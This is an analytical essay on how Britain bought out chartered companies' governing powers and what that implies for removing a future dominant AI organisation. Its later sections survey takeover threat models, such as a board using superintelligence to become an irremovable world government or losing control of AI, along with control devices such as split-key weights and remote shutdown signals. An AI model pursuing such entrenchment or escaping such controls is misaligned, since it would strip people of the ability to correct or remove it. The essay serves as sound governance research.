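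| Buyer's first valuation | £106,431 | None published before the agreed terms | £4,435,225, from the Cave Commission, before deductions for land |
| Cash paid | £300,000 | £865,000 | £3,750,000 |
| Who finally bore it | Canada | British taxpayers, who had recovered nothing by 1904; Nigeria bore the royalties | Southern Rhodesia £2 million, Britain £1.75 million |
| Rights retained | Land round the posts, a claim to a twentieth of the Fertile Belt, trade | Trading stations, trade, half of mining royalties in a defined area for 99 years | Minerals, railways, 4 million acres |
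| How the price was settled | The Colonial Secretary proposed terms and threatened a court hearing | The Chancellor and the company's governor agreed it, then Parliament voted | A court ruling, a commission's award, then a government offer |
| Who was excluded | First Nations and the people of Red River | African rulers and inhabitants | Almost all Africans |

The companies gave up different things and would have faced different futures if they had refused, so we cannot judge who bargained well from the cash figures alone.

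### The lowest price a company would accept

A company has to compare any offer with its outside option, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. Let V be the value to the company of continuing to govern, including any income that depends on governing. Let q be the chance that it will lose its power without compensation. If it refuses to sell, it keeps V with probability 1 − q and gets nothing with probability q, so refusing is worth (1 − q)V on average. This is its reserve price, the lowest payment it would accept. If B is the most the buyer will pay, a deal is possible at any price P where:

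(1 − q)V ≤ P ≤ B

Suppose that governing is worth £1 million to a company and that a buyer will pay up to £600,000.

| Chance of losing power unpaid (q) | Company's reserve price | Possible prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1,000,000 | None |
| 40 per cent | £600,000 | £600,000 only |
| 70 per cent | £300,000 | £300,000 to £600,000 |
| 100 per cent | £0 | Anything up to £600,000 |

At 70 per cent, both sides would gain from any price between £300,000 and £600,000, but they could still argue for months about the exact price. A company that has enough money to wait will probably get a price near the top of that range, and one that is running out of money will probably get one near the bottom.

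The example keeps B fixed, but a buyer who expects to get a territory for nothing won't pay much for it. Suppose the territory is worth £600,000 to the buyer, and trying to take it without agreement would cost £100,000 in legal fees, delay and lost reputation. With q at 70 per cent, the buyer can expect to gain £420,000 by taking it, or £320,000 after costs. It should therefore pay no more than £280,000 to be certain of getting the territory, but the company wants at least £300,000, so they could not agree. With q at 80 per cent, the company would accept £200,000 and the buyer would pay up to £220,000, so they could.

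A stronger threat thus lowers both the most the buyer will pay and the least the company will accept. If the company values the territory more than the buyer does, they can agree on a price only if carrying out the threat would be expensive. If the buyer values it more, some price will suit both, however weak the threat.

The political scientist James Fearon applies similar reasoning to states in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because both sides lose something by fighting, there should be a settlement that both prefer to war. If a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins, that state should accept anything above 50 and its opponent should concede anything up to 70. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to find a settlement in that range.

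### What moved the price in each case

Granville's threat to send the Hudson's Bay Company's title to the Judicial Committee raised q. The company was already willing to stop governing, so for this bargain V has to include the land as well. Kimberley had suggested that £1 million in bonds might satisfy the shareholders. If they valued their position at that much, £300,000 in cash alone was worth accepting only if they saw at least a 70 per cent chance of losing everything. But they were also keeping land. At the £550,000 that the company agreed to take for its twentieth in 1876, the package came to £850,000, and a 15 per cent chance would have been enough. Discounting the later sum at 5 per cent raises that figure to about 30 per cent. The threat therefore did not have to be very frightening, especially as Kimberley's £1 million was an asking price and probably more than the shareholders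 would have settled for.

The threat also raised the most that Canada would pay, since the judges might have ruled for the company. Granville could change both sides' limits because neither knew how the judges would decide.

For the British South Africa Company, V consisted of the profit or loss from governing and the protection that governing gave the company's property. The board had described that protection in its secret memorandum of April 1918. The judgment that July took away the land that might have made governing profitable, but it also made the directors more anxious about the company's remaining property. *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* recounts that one director, H. Wilson Fox, wrote in September that the findings left the company's rights in Northern Rhodesia "in a position of considerable uncertainty". Giving up government would save money but might expose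 the minerals to a hostile settler legislature.

The Colonial Office reduced that danger when it agreed to protect the minerals in the new constitution. The company now had little reason to keep governing at a loss, so V was low and probably negative. In the model, a company with a negative V would pay to leave. But the judges had held that if the Crown ended company rule, it must repay the company's proper spending on government, so Britain paid the company £3.75 million, mainly to settle that debt rather than to buy its power.

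According to *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy*, the company's most important gain was that governments explicitly recognised its disputed claims, above all to minerals, as property. Recognition cost the Treasury nothing in 1923 and eventually earned the company far more than the cash payment.

The company had also tried to improve its outside option by negotiating with two buyers at once, openly with the Colonial Office and secretly with the Union of South Africa. It could no longer threaten to sell to the Union after the settlers voted against joining it in October 1922. Four months later, Britain offered £2,465,000 less than the Union had, though for fewer assets.

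In the Niger case the Crown could set q at 100 per cent whenever it chose, because the charter allowed revocation even if the company was not at fault. The company was also losing £22,000 to £24,000 a year on government. It stood to lose its practical monopoly of trade, but its share price rose, which suggests that investors expected little harm. Its reserve price for the power to govern may therefore have been close to nothing. Dr Clark, the member for Caithness, told the Commons he would rather have cut the payment entirely.

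One reason the government paid so much more may be that many of its supporters did not care about the price. Gibson Bowles thought some of the valuations too generous but, according to Hansard, told the House that "we cannot haggle over the terms of the purchase of this Empire". W. F. Lawrence, a Liverpool member with an interest in the Imperial British East Africa Company's sale, compared the two settlements. He said the East Africa company had received only 10s 6d in the pound, although it had set up a government 800 miles inland without a great river to help it. The Niger company's shareholders were getting more than three pounds for each pound of cash they had put in.

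A less respectable explanation is that the company had friends in power. One MP complained that a member of the government negotiating the price was a shareholder (Hansard). This is grounds for suspicion, but it does not show that he influenced the price. The payment covered land, plant and a debt as well as the company's loss of power, so the overpayment, if there was one, was smaller than £865,000.

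### Why a ruler is harder to buy out than a company

The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain without cost will agree on the arrangement that maximizes their combined gains, whoever held the rights at the start. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory study, tests a version about government, in which people should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided among them, as long as nothing gets in the way of a deal. If this were true, a country that would be better off under a new government could always pay the old one to leave.

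The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2003 that the commitment problem can prevent a ruler from being bought out: a bargain fails when one side cannot make a believable promise to keep its part later. The state enforces contracts between firms, but a sovereign ruler controls the state, so nobody can enforce his promises. If he is paid first, he can keep the money and stay. If he leaves first, his successors control the state and have little reason to pay someone who can no longer harm them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) use this point in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* to explain why some rulers keep their own countries poor.

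In their model, a ruler decides whether to adopt a technology or institution that would raise output at no cost. Citizens can then replace him, and if they do, he gets nothing from then on. The change may make him easier to replace. For example, new factories may enrich a rival class, or trouble may break out in regions where he had not thought to post soldiers. Without this risk, no ruler in the model would block the change, because higher output would make him richer and more popular.

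The trade-off depends on how secure he is. Suppose that a ruler's income would be 100 without the change and 120 with it:

| Ruler's position | Chance of staying in power, without and with the change | Expected income, without and with the change | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 99 and 97 per cent | 99 and 116 | Allows it |
| Fairly strong but threatened | 90 and 60 per cent | 90 and 72 | Blocks it |
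| Facing strong competition | 20 and 25 per cent | 20 and 30 | Allows it |

Rulers who are neither entrenched nor facing strong competitors have the most to lose from change. An entrenched ruler can survive the disturbance, and a ruler with strong competitors is likely to fall unless he gives people what they want. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the British aristocracy, which was secure, accepted industrialisation in the nineteenth century, while the rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted it. They also find that rulers block change more often when power is more lucrative, and less often when a foreign enemy might conquer a backward country.

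The British South Africa Company only partly fits this account. Until 1918 it held on to power partly because its directors thought a less sympathetic government might take its property, and some of them still feared this after the Colonial Office had promised to protect the minerals. But in the model a fallen ruler gets nothing, while the company's shareholders could give up governing and still own mineral rights and railways, which is probably the main reason they were easier to buy out than a tsar.

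*The Political Coase Theorem* offers some experimental support for Acemoglu's argument. Players who had more ways to commit themselves reached better outcomes overall, even when one player could commit more firmly than another, and even when using these commitments meant redistributing political power. Players in a laboratory have much less at stake than rulers, but the experiment isolates commitment from most other causes of political failure.

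Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments fail to agree. One is that each side has private information that the other needs, but also has a reason to lie about it. Before the war of 1904, Japan knew more than Russia did about how good the Japanese army was. Telling the Russians this would not have convinced them, because they would have assumed Japan was bluffing, and explaining its plans would have helped them prepare.

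The other reason is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal, a problem that is worst when power is shifting. Suppose two states are dividing revenue of 100 a year for ever, and a 10 per cent yearly discount makes the whole stream worth 1,000. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 per cent chance from next year, and a war would cost it 100. Fighting now is worth 700 to it on average. If it waits, the rising state will offer it only enough to prevent a war next year, which is 100, or 90 after a year's discount. Even if the rising state gives up all of this year's revenue, peace is worth only 190 to the declining state. Both could do better by dividing the revenue more evenly for ever, but the rising state can't bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger.

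Fearon also considers disputes over something that cannot be divided, but thinks they rarely explain war well because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. The chartered companies held several kinds of rights, so buyers could take the power to govern and leave the companies their land, trade or minerals.

### How the Crown, the courts and Parliament made promises believable

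Sir Edmund Head described a problem like Fearon's in January 1868, when he warned that once Canada controlled Rupert's Land, it could tax the Hudson's Bay Company until the company accepted any terms. Canada could promise not to, but it would have had to enforce that promise against itself. Two sovereign states would have had no higher authority to solve this problem, but Britain had authority over both Canada and the company. Its Rupert's Land Act made the transfer of power wait until the company and the Queen had agreed on terms.

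The Hudson's Bay Company had already sealed its deed of surrender when resistance at Red River led Canada to withhold the £300,000 and refuse the territory in late 1869. Canada could have used the delay to demand a lower price, but it did not, and the company received its money on the agreed terms.

Because Britain paid promptly, the companies had to rely less on its promises. It paid the British South Africa Company on the day the company's rule in Southern Rhodesia ended. It paid the Niger company in cash, borrowing most of the money. The government would repay the lenders from money Parliament voted each year, or from the Consolidated Fund, the government's general account, if those votes fell short (Hansard). The lenders, rather than the company, bore the risk that a later Parliament would refuse to pay. They were used to lending to the British government at less than 3 per cent, which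 suggests they thought this risk was very small.

Bargains with the Crown also outlasted the ministers who made them. Hicks Beach reminded the Commons that Lord Granville had ordered the drafting of the Niger charter in May 1885, shortly before his government resigned, and that the charter was issued two governments later (Hansard). A company dealing with a personal ruler would have had to start again with each successor.

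Court rulings and the commissions that followed them dealt with some of the private information. The judges settled who owned Southern Rhodesia's land, and the Cave Commission then examined the company's accounts and heard from its opponents. In the Niger case, nobody outside the government made a similar check. One member protested that the House would normally have sent such a purchase to a select committee to hear evidence, and that he couldn't tell from the published papers what it was paying for (Hansard). Thomas Bayley, who supported Dillon's amendment, could not see why the sum in the Bill was £50,000 higher than in the Treasury minute of 30 June. The difference equals the premium for redeeming the territory's debt, so the minute had probably listed the debt at face value.

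Members also had no way to check Hicks Beach's claim that the company had written down its property too heavily. Dillon suspected that, if the claim was true, the company had been hiding its profits from the public. Bowles pointed out that the company had written off 18 per cent in 1894, before anyone was discussing a sale, and only 12 per cent in its latest accounts, which he thought reasonable for buildings and steamers on the Niger. If he was right, the government had no good reason to pay more than the balance sheet value.

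These institutions were not neutral. The Crown was the buyer on the Niger and one of the claimants in Southern Rhodesia, where its own judges awarded it the land. The company could still trust the Crown to pay, since the same judges had ruled that the Crown owed it repayment. Ministers also had reason to treat investors fairly if they wanted private capital for later colonies, and some of those investors sat in Parliament. First Nations and Africans had much less reason to trust the same courts, which had reduced or denied their claims to land. The Métis won their own terms only after occupying a fort.

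### Staying out, and getting paid for decades

The buyers also had to believe that the companies would not try to govern again. Unlike a deposed ruler who keeps an army or loyal officials, these companies could not threaten to come back. After the transfer, the Crown controlled the police and could change the law without a company's consent, and a company that tried to collect taxes would have been breaking the law. On the Niger, the Crown also bought the barracks and the war material.

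The settlements kept the companies out of government, but it was harder to keep them from using their wealth. Clark told the Commons that every employee of the Niger company had to agree to leave the country when his contract ended, so that he could not set up as a rival. He also said the company held all the good trading sites. Revoking the charter changed neither. The settlements also left the companies free to influence those who governed. In Northern Rhodesia, forty years after it had stopped governing there, the British South Africa Company used its royalties to support parties that stood for white minority rule.

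Promises of long-term income were the least secure part of each bargain. The Hudson's Bay Company sold its share of the prairie over ninety years, and the East India Company's shareholders received their fixed dividend for forty. In both cases, the state that had made or accepted the promise still ruled the territory when the payments fell due. Companies did worse where British rule was ending. The Niger company's successors sold their royalty for less than six years' income, and the British South Africa Company accepted less than a tenth of what it had asked for its Zambian minerals.

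Sharing future income saved both sides from guessing what prairie farms or Nigerian minerals would be worth. But the company then had to rely for decades on a promise, often one that a government not yet formed would have to keep. A lump sum is riskier for the buyer, because the asset may turn out to be worthless, but it leaves the seller with less to fear from the next government.

### Does payment reward wrongdoing?

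Critics of the Niger settlement thought the government was rewarding a company for breaking its charter. Lawrence told the Commons that Lord Aberdare, then the company's chairman, had suggested at its 1885 annual meeting that a monopoly would be in the company's interest. The charter of 1886 banned monopolies, but rival traders mostly disappeared anyway. In 1887 they paid £2,333 in customs duties and spent more on licences than the company did, but ten years later they paid £232 and bought no licences. Clark argued that the company had also violated the Berlin Act, the international agreement of 1885 that required free trade on the river, and that this alone would have justified taking its power without compensation.

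The government could reply that it was not judging the company's past. It wanted to control the territory itself, and a long dispute over the company's conduct would have delayed that. The company also remained liable for any valid French claim against it. But this reply covers only claims that someone was able to make. The government had fined the people of Brass for their rising and gave them no share of the £865,000. Ministers could have held back part of the price to compensate people the company had harmed, but they do not seem to have considered it. The Cave Commission later proposed a similar deduction for land that the British South Africa Company had given away.

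The critics also feared that other companies would run up losses and ask the government to cover them. The strength of that temptation depended on the terms. The Niger company got back all its past deficits with interest at about 2 per cent. For every £100 it spent on government in 1893, it received about £112 in 1899, worth about £84 in 1893 at a 5 per cent discount rate. A company that expected these terms would have had little reason to save money.

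The British South Africa Company did much worse. It received less than half of the deficits it had claimed, without interest. For any £100 it spent in 1903, it got back at most about £48 in 1923, which was worth about £18 in 1903. A company that foresaw this result would have expected to lose about £82 on every extra £100 it spent. Dillon had feared that the Niger payment would oblige Parliament to pay this company too, but its claim rested on the 1918 judgment and had to pass an independent commission.

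The danger is therefore real when a government promises to repay whatever a company has lost, and smaller when outsiders check the spending and the company bears part of it. The East India Company could not increase its 1833 price by governing expensively, because Parliament had fixed the sum.

### Were the companies too weak to refuse?

All three companies were in a poor position to resist. The Hudson's Bay Company could not even stop Canada from building a road across its land. Imperial troops were already stationed in the Niger company's territory. The British South Africa Company wanted to leave, and its extended charter was due for revision again in 1924. On this view, payment only made it more comfortable for the companies to accept what the Crown could have imposed.

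Payment did not persuade any of these companies to give up power they could have kept against the Crown's will. The company in Southern Rhodesia would have left for less without its legal claim to repayment. But dismissing the company would have made the Crown liable for the full repayment, which the settlement reduced.

Revoking the Niger charter would have ended the company's power to govern, but the company would still have owned its buildings, its steamers and the land it had bought privately. Whoever governed the territory next would also have inherited the £250,000 debt, because, as Hicks Beach told the Commons on 14 July, it was charged on the territory's customs and other public revenues, not on the company's assets (Hansard). The objection therefore applies mainly to the £300,000 for past deficits and to whatever part of the £150,000 was for disruption to business, both of which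 ministers could legally have refused to pay.

Even if Britain had refused, the Niger would have been expensive to govern. Bowles estimated that administration would cost Britain about £100,000 in the first year, compared with the company's yearly loss of £24,000. At £100,000 a year, the entire purchase price equalled less than nine years of running costs. Britain therefore had good reason to want an orderly handover from a company that knew the country. That may have been worth paying £300,000 more than the law required, though nobody can check this because Britain did not try the alternative.

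In the Hudson's Bay case, Britain could have passed an Act to take the territory without the company's agreement. Its ministers chose to require consent, at a time when they feared American expansion and did not want to fight the shareholders in court. The company had asked for £1 million, and its military weakness helps explain why it accepted £300,000. Canada still paid nearly three times its own delegates' valuation, partly because the company had a legal claim to the land.

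A credible threat lowered the company's price to what a buyer could afford, and payment made it unnecessary to carry out the threat. None of the buyers faced a seller that could safely ignore the threat. If q is close to zero, the price has to cover the full value of governing, and the buyer must also find a way to enforce the bargain on a seller that has nobody above it.

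## What a dominant AI body would have to sell, and who could pay

Britain could end each chartered company's rule, whatever it then owed the shareholders. Several researchers now worry that an organisation controlling the most advanced AI might become impossible to remove. To buy out such a dominant AI body, a government would need to know what the body owned, who was entitled to the money and whether anyone could raise it. The answers depend heavily on the body's legal form.

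### The fear of a permanent authority

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, sets out the worry step by step. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task that people do, more cheaply than they can. The first project to build it would have to decide whose orders it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other military powers and stop anyone from building a rival system. The board would then be a world government in practice, and it would give power back only if it chose to.

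Forethought admits that this is speculative. Progress would have to be very fast and stay inside one project, because nobody would end up dominant if competitors soon caught up. But MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if a world government did emerge, its constitution could survive for an extremely long time, since no rival states would compete with it and AI could help keep it in place. They also imagine two countries binding their automated armies to obey a treaty between them. The same technique could keep a bad constitution in force long after the people living under it wanted to change it.

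Others think the greater danger is having no such authority. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states jointly halt dangerous AI development until it can proceed safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which fears that superintelligence built too early could kill everyone. They concede that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarian power, but think the current path carries more. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race between the United States and China could end with one side overtaken, a war, or humans losing control of AI. They don't trust a national monopoly either, because an American one could empower a dictator at home.

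The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Forethought tentatively favours an international project, and wants it to be temporary because of the fear it describes. They disagree mostly about whether an AI race or a world government would be the harder mistake to correct. A race that ended in extinction would be irreversible, and a world government might be too.

As of early December 2026, no international body appears to hold such power. In mid-2025, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that no international organisation was running a frontier AI project, and no national government was publicly known to be running one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) wrote in the version of their paper published in July that the political will for their agreement did not yet exist. In October, Rendall and colleagues still discussed an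 international agency and an international monopoly only as proposals.

Those proposals take three main forms, and each would leave a future buyer with something different to buy:

| | Inspectorate | Joint developer | Company with public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its power | States' promises to obey its rules | Its own AI, and members' promises not to build rivals | Its own AI, and perhaps the only licence to build it |
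| What a buyer could get | Equipment and offices | Data centres, chips, models and patents | Shares, and through them everything the company owns |
| Who could claim payment | Nobody, except perhaps staff | Member states and other investors | Shareholders |
| Who could pay | Member states | Member states, partly to themselves | The host government, a group of governments or private investors |

### An inspectorate that owns no AI

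An inspectorate would check that others were not building dangerous AI, without building any itself. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines one called the Coalition Technical Body. Each country would pass its own laws to allow checks on AI research, and the Technical Body would coordinate them. Member states could use sanctions and restrict the assets of outsiders who tried to build superintelligence.

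A buyout makes little sense for a body like this. Its authority would consist of obligations that states had accepted, and states do not usually pay to be released from a treaty they all want to end. It would have no shareholders who had gone without dividends and no trade to lose. Its officials might fight to keep their jobs, but governments could settle that with pensions. The owners of AI companies it had restricted would have the largest financial grievance, and they would already want it gone.

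The difficulty is getting states to agree to end it. MIRI's draft agreement sets out how states can amend it, settle disputes and withdraw in an orderly way. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a similar halt, has a related draft treaty. Article XV of that treaty gives it unlimited duration but lets a state leave on twelve months' notice if the state decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During those months, the state must help the inspectors certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves.

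A state could therefore leave the treaty without regaining the freedom to do what the treaty forbids. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent superintelligence, since otherwise any government could give notice and start building a year later. It also means that withdrawal would do little to reduce the inspectorate's authority. With no expiry date, the inspectorate would last until its members agreed to close it or enough of them left.

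A twenty-five-year expiry date might end the treaty just when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, inspection would get harder with time, and inspectors would probably need more intrusive powers.

### A joint developer that owns the computers and the models

A joint developer would build advanced AI for its members and stop them from building it separately. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for one. It names nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could join later. The organisation would own the models and other intellectual property. Half its computing power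 would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Members would need its approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

The United States would hold 52 per cent of this body's equity, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that had agreed not to train frontier models would get 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Companies could buy shares for the profits but would get no votes.

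If the whole organisation were sold for $1 trillion and the money divided by equity, the United States would receive $520 billion, the other founders $150 billion, the countries that had held back $100 billion and the later investors $230 billion. If the United States were the buyer, its own share would reduce its net cost to $480 billion. But a sale to one member would defeat the main purpose of the project, which was to keep any single country from controlling superintelligence.

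The physical assets would be the easiest to transfer. A buyer can inspect a data centre and take possession of it, as the Crown took over the Niger company's barracks. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, are harder to transfer because a seller can hand over one copy and keep another, which was impossible with steamers or land. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights, if that proves technically feasible, and giving each founding member a part, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. A buyer would then need at least six of the nine governments to cooperate before it could use the models.

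The organisation could not transfer most of the staff to a buyer. Under Forethought's proposal, it would contract the work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and those companies would employ the people who knew how to build the models. Those people could also resign the day after a sale.

The power to approve or refuse other people's training runs would come from the members' own promises, so they could take it back without buying it. But investors might say they had bought their shares on the understanding that the monopoly would continue. Hicks Beach accepted a similar argument for paying the Niger company in 1899. A treaty could prevent such a claim by stating in advance that the monopoly was temporary and that nobody would receive compensation for losing it.

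Forethought's draft describes the whole arrangement as interim and requires a definitive one within five years of the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Forethought includes the time limit because it thinks designing a good world government is very hard and people will do it better later, with AI to help them.

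But the draft has no clause on withdrawal or on dissolving the organisation. It does not specify what would happen if the members missed the deadline, or how to value their shares if they closed the project. Amendments would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any of them with its 52 per cent. The British South Africa Company's charter also came up for review after a fixed period, but the Crown could impose new terms from outside. Members of a joint developer would be renegotiating with each other, and by then the project might be stronger than any of them.

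### A company with public authority

Bostrom would build on the companies that already exist. In the fullest version of his plan, governments help one American corporation get far ahead, for instance with subsidies and rules that hold back its competitors. The United States could require a licence to develop AGI and give the only one to this company. People, funds and governments around the world could buy its shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 per cent for any one country.

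He argues that ownership would be wider than under an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's people. Using ordinary company law would also be quicker than inventing a new institution. The American government could still regulate the company, block unsafe products and halt development of more advanced models until the company met safety standards.

Forethought takes the opposite view of private control, pointing out that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for political power, and that a chief executive might outwit the board or ignore it once AGI existed. It also thinks a company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's home state starts with far more force and could step in. If so, a company would be the easiest dominant body to remove as long as the state stayed stronger.

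Bostrom's plan calls for legal devices that make it "as difficult and costly as possible" for a government to seize the company, because investors would otherwise stay away. The company could place data centres and models in several countries. Its American data centres might run only while enough foreign governments kept sending them coded messages, so those governments could together shut them down if the United States broke its commitments. The United States would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. A compulsory purchase would arguably break that promise even at the full market price, so the government would have to find willing sellers.

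A buyer would at least know what to buy, because shares carry a claim on everything the company owns. But Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes each. Suppose a company had a million shares with one vote each and 2,000 shares with a thousand votes each. The owners of the 2,000 shares would have two-thirds of the votes but only 0.2 per cent of the profits. A buyer could gain control by making those few people very rich and paying the other shareholders nothing.

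The licence, unlike the shares, would be a public power, comparable to the Niger company's right to govern, and the state that granted it could set an end date. Without one, the share price would include the licence's value, and taxpayers would later have to pay the market rate to buy back a privilege their government had given away. Bostrom intends his plan for the period before full superintelligence and expects governance to change fundamentally afterwards, but he sets no expiry date for the company's special status and no procedure for ending it. He does mention that some existing AI companies have committed to step aside for a competing project under certain conditions. A company that did so would be retired without payment, but only if it judged that the conditions had been met.

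### Intelsat and the OpenAI Foundation

Two organisations have already gone through changes more like these than any chartered company did. The first is Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Bostrom describes its member countries as shareholders whose votes were largely proportional to their investment in the system and their use of it. The United States dominated at first and later lost some of its power.

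Intelsat's members made interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones that took effect in 1973, so a temporary arrangement can be replaced by a lasting one on roughly the promised terms. In July 2001 they moved the satellites and the business into a private company and received shares in it. They were under pressure from an American law of 2000, which threatened to restrict Intelsat's access to the American market unless it privatised. A small intergovernmental organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving poorer and more remote countries. In January 2005 private equity firms bought the company for about $3 billion and took on about $2 billion of its debt.

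When Intelsat turned its memberships into shares in 2001, nobody had to agree on what it was worth. The members found out from a buyer three and a half years later. A joint AI developer could also leave its valuation to a later buyer, since Forethought's draft already gives its members equity. But Intelsat never governed anyone, and it had competitors, including a Soviet-led satellite network. Its privatisation also moved assets from governments to investors, whereas governments trying to recover authority from an AI body would want that authority returned to them.

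The second case is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it announced a reorganisation that gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, and it kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

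The foundation's $130 billion stake shows that lawyers and investors can put a figure on a nonprofit's financial interest in a leading AI company. That figure is not the price of control, because the foundation did not sell control and continued to appoint the people in charge. The chartered companies, by contrast, gave up governing and kept property. The foundation's stake was also in shares, so nobody had to find $130 billion in cash.

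### What the leading companies are worth

A dominant AI body would probably grow out of today's leading companies or hire them, so their market values give some idea of what buying it out would cost.

| Company | Value | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Offer price of $83 a share, November 2026, counting staff options and restricted shares | Confirmed by its stock market listing |
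| Anthropic | About $1.7 trillion | About $95 a share on the afternoon of 19 November, on the same count of shares | Calculated |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | Funding round completed in March 2026 | Confirmed |
| OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | Funding round still open in early December 2026 | Reported |

The $1.5 trillion figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares rose as high as $114.99 on their first day, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion, before falling back. A purchase price agreed that day could have been wrong by several hundred billion dollars within hours.

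The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* gives OpenAI's confirmed valuation, with the headline in Singapore dollars. The higher valuation of $1.25 trillion is less certain. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, described it in November as reported. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, wrote on 2 December, citing the *Financial Times*, that OpenAI had extended the round.

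These prices measure the profits investors expect from companies with strong competitors. A company holding the world's only licence to build AGI would be worth much more if investors thought it could keep the licence. But as with the Hudson's Bay Company in 1863, nobody could tell from the price how much investors were paying for the right to govern.

The buyer would also take on the company's obligations. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing with partners such as Amazon and Google. It also reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and six other founders together own about 10 per cent of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. They would be among the largest individual beneficiaries of a buyout.

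Only the richest governments, alone or together, could pay sums like these. At 4 per cent interest, borrowing $1.5 trillion would cost $60 billion a year. Forethought thinks it might be politically quite difficult to put even $1 trillion into a single AI project, and voters might object more if the money went to existing shareholders. Governments could spread the cost by paying in bonds or a share of future profits, as Britain did with the Niger company's royalties.

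This assumes that governments still have an economy of their own to tax. If one organisation came to run nearly all the world's production, which Forethought considers possible, any government trying to buy it out would have to raise most of the money from the organisation itself.

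## Would a dominant AI body accept payment and stay out of power?

A government that could raise the money would still need a willing seller. The chartered companies sold under five conditions, though not every company met all of them: the Crown could impose terms on them, they might lose their power without compensation, governing had become a burden, their shareholders wanted money, and they could not take a territory back afterwards. An AI body might meet most of these conditions at first and none later, so the outcome depends heavily on whether states can still overrule it.

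### While states can still overrule it

The American government overruled a leading AI company in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. A source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) said the company had 90 minutes to do so. Anthropic complied, although it thought the order rested on a misunderstanding.

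A government that can have an AI product switched off in an afternoon has a power no Colonial Secretary had over the Hudson's Bay Company's trade, but it can't necessarily take over the company that makes the product. In February the Department of War threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to change Anthropic's terms of service. As the commentator jhallard notes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, it remains unclear how the Act could have applied. Only the United States had the power to give such orders, and if it bought out an American company, other governments would face the same company under a different owner.

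The threat of losing power without being paid is weaker, at least in the United States. The Constitution's Takings Clause, as Lawfare explains, prevents the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take equity in AI companies, the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argued that this clause forbade it. Sanders defended the proposal by saying that the companies had built AI from other people's writing, art and code without permission or payment. Labouchere had similarly objected to paying the Niger company for a monopoly it had no right to. A court that agreed with Sanders might lower the price, but no government could count on such a ruling.

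The threat would also need political support. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, called the senator's plan a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* predicts that each government's decision will depend on how it perceives the risk and on leaps in AI development, so the threat might become believable only after a scare.

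A threat to take away a company's power without compensation would be most believable if the government had granted that power, for example through an exclusive licence to build AGI. If the licence stated from the start that the government could revoke it without compensation, the company would be in the Royal Niger Company's position. It could lose its authority without payment and still own its data centres.

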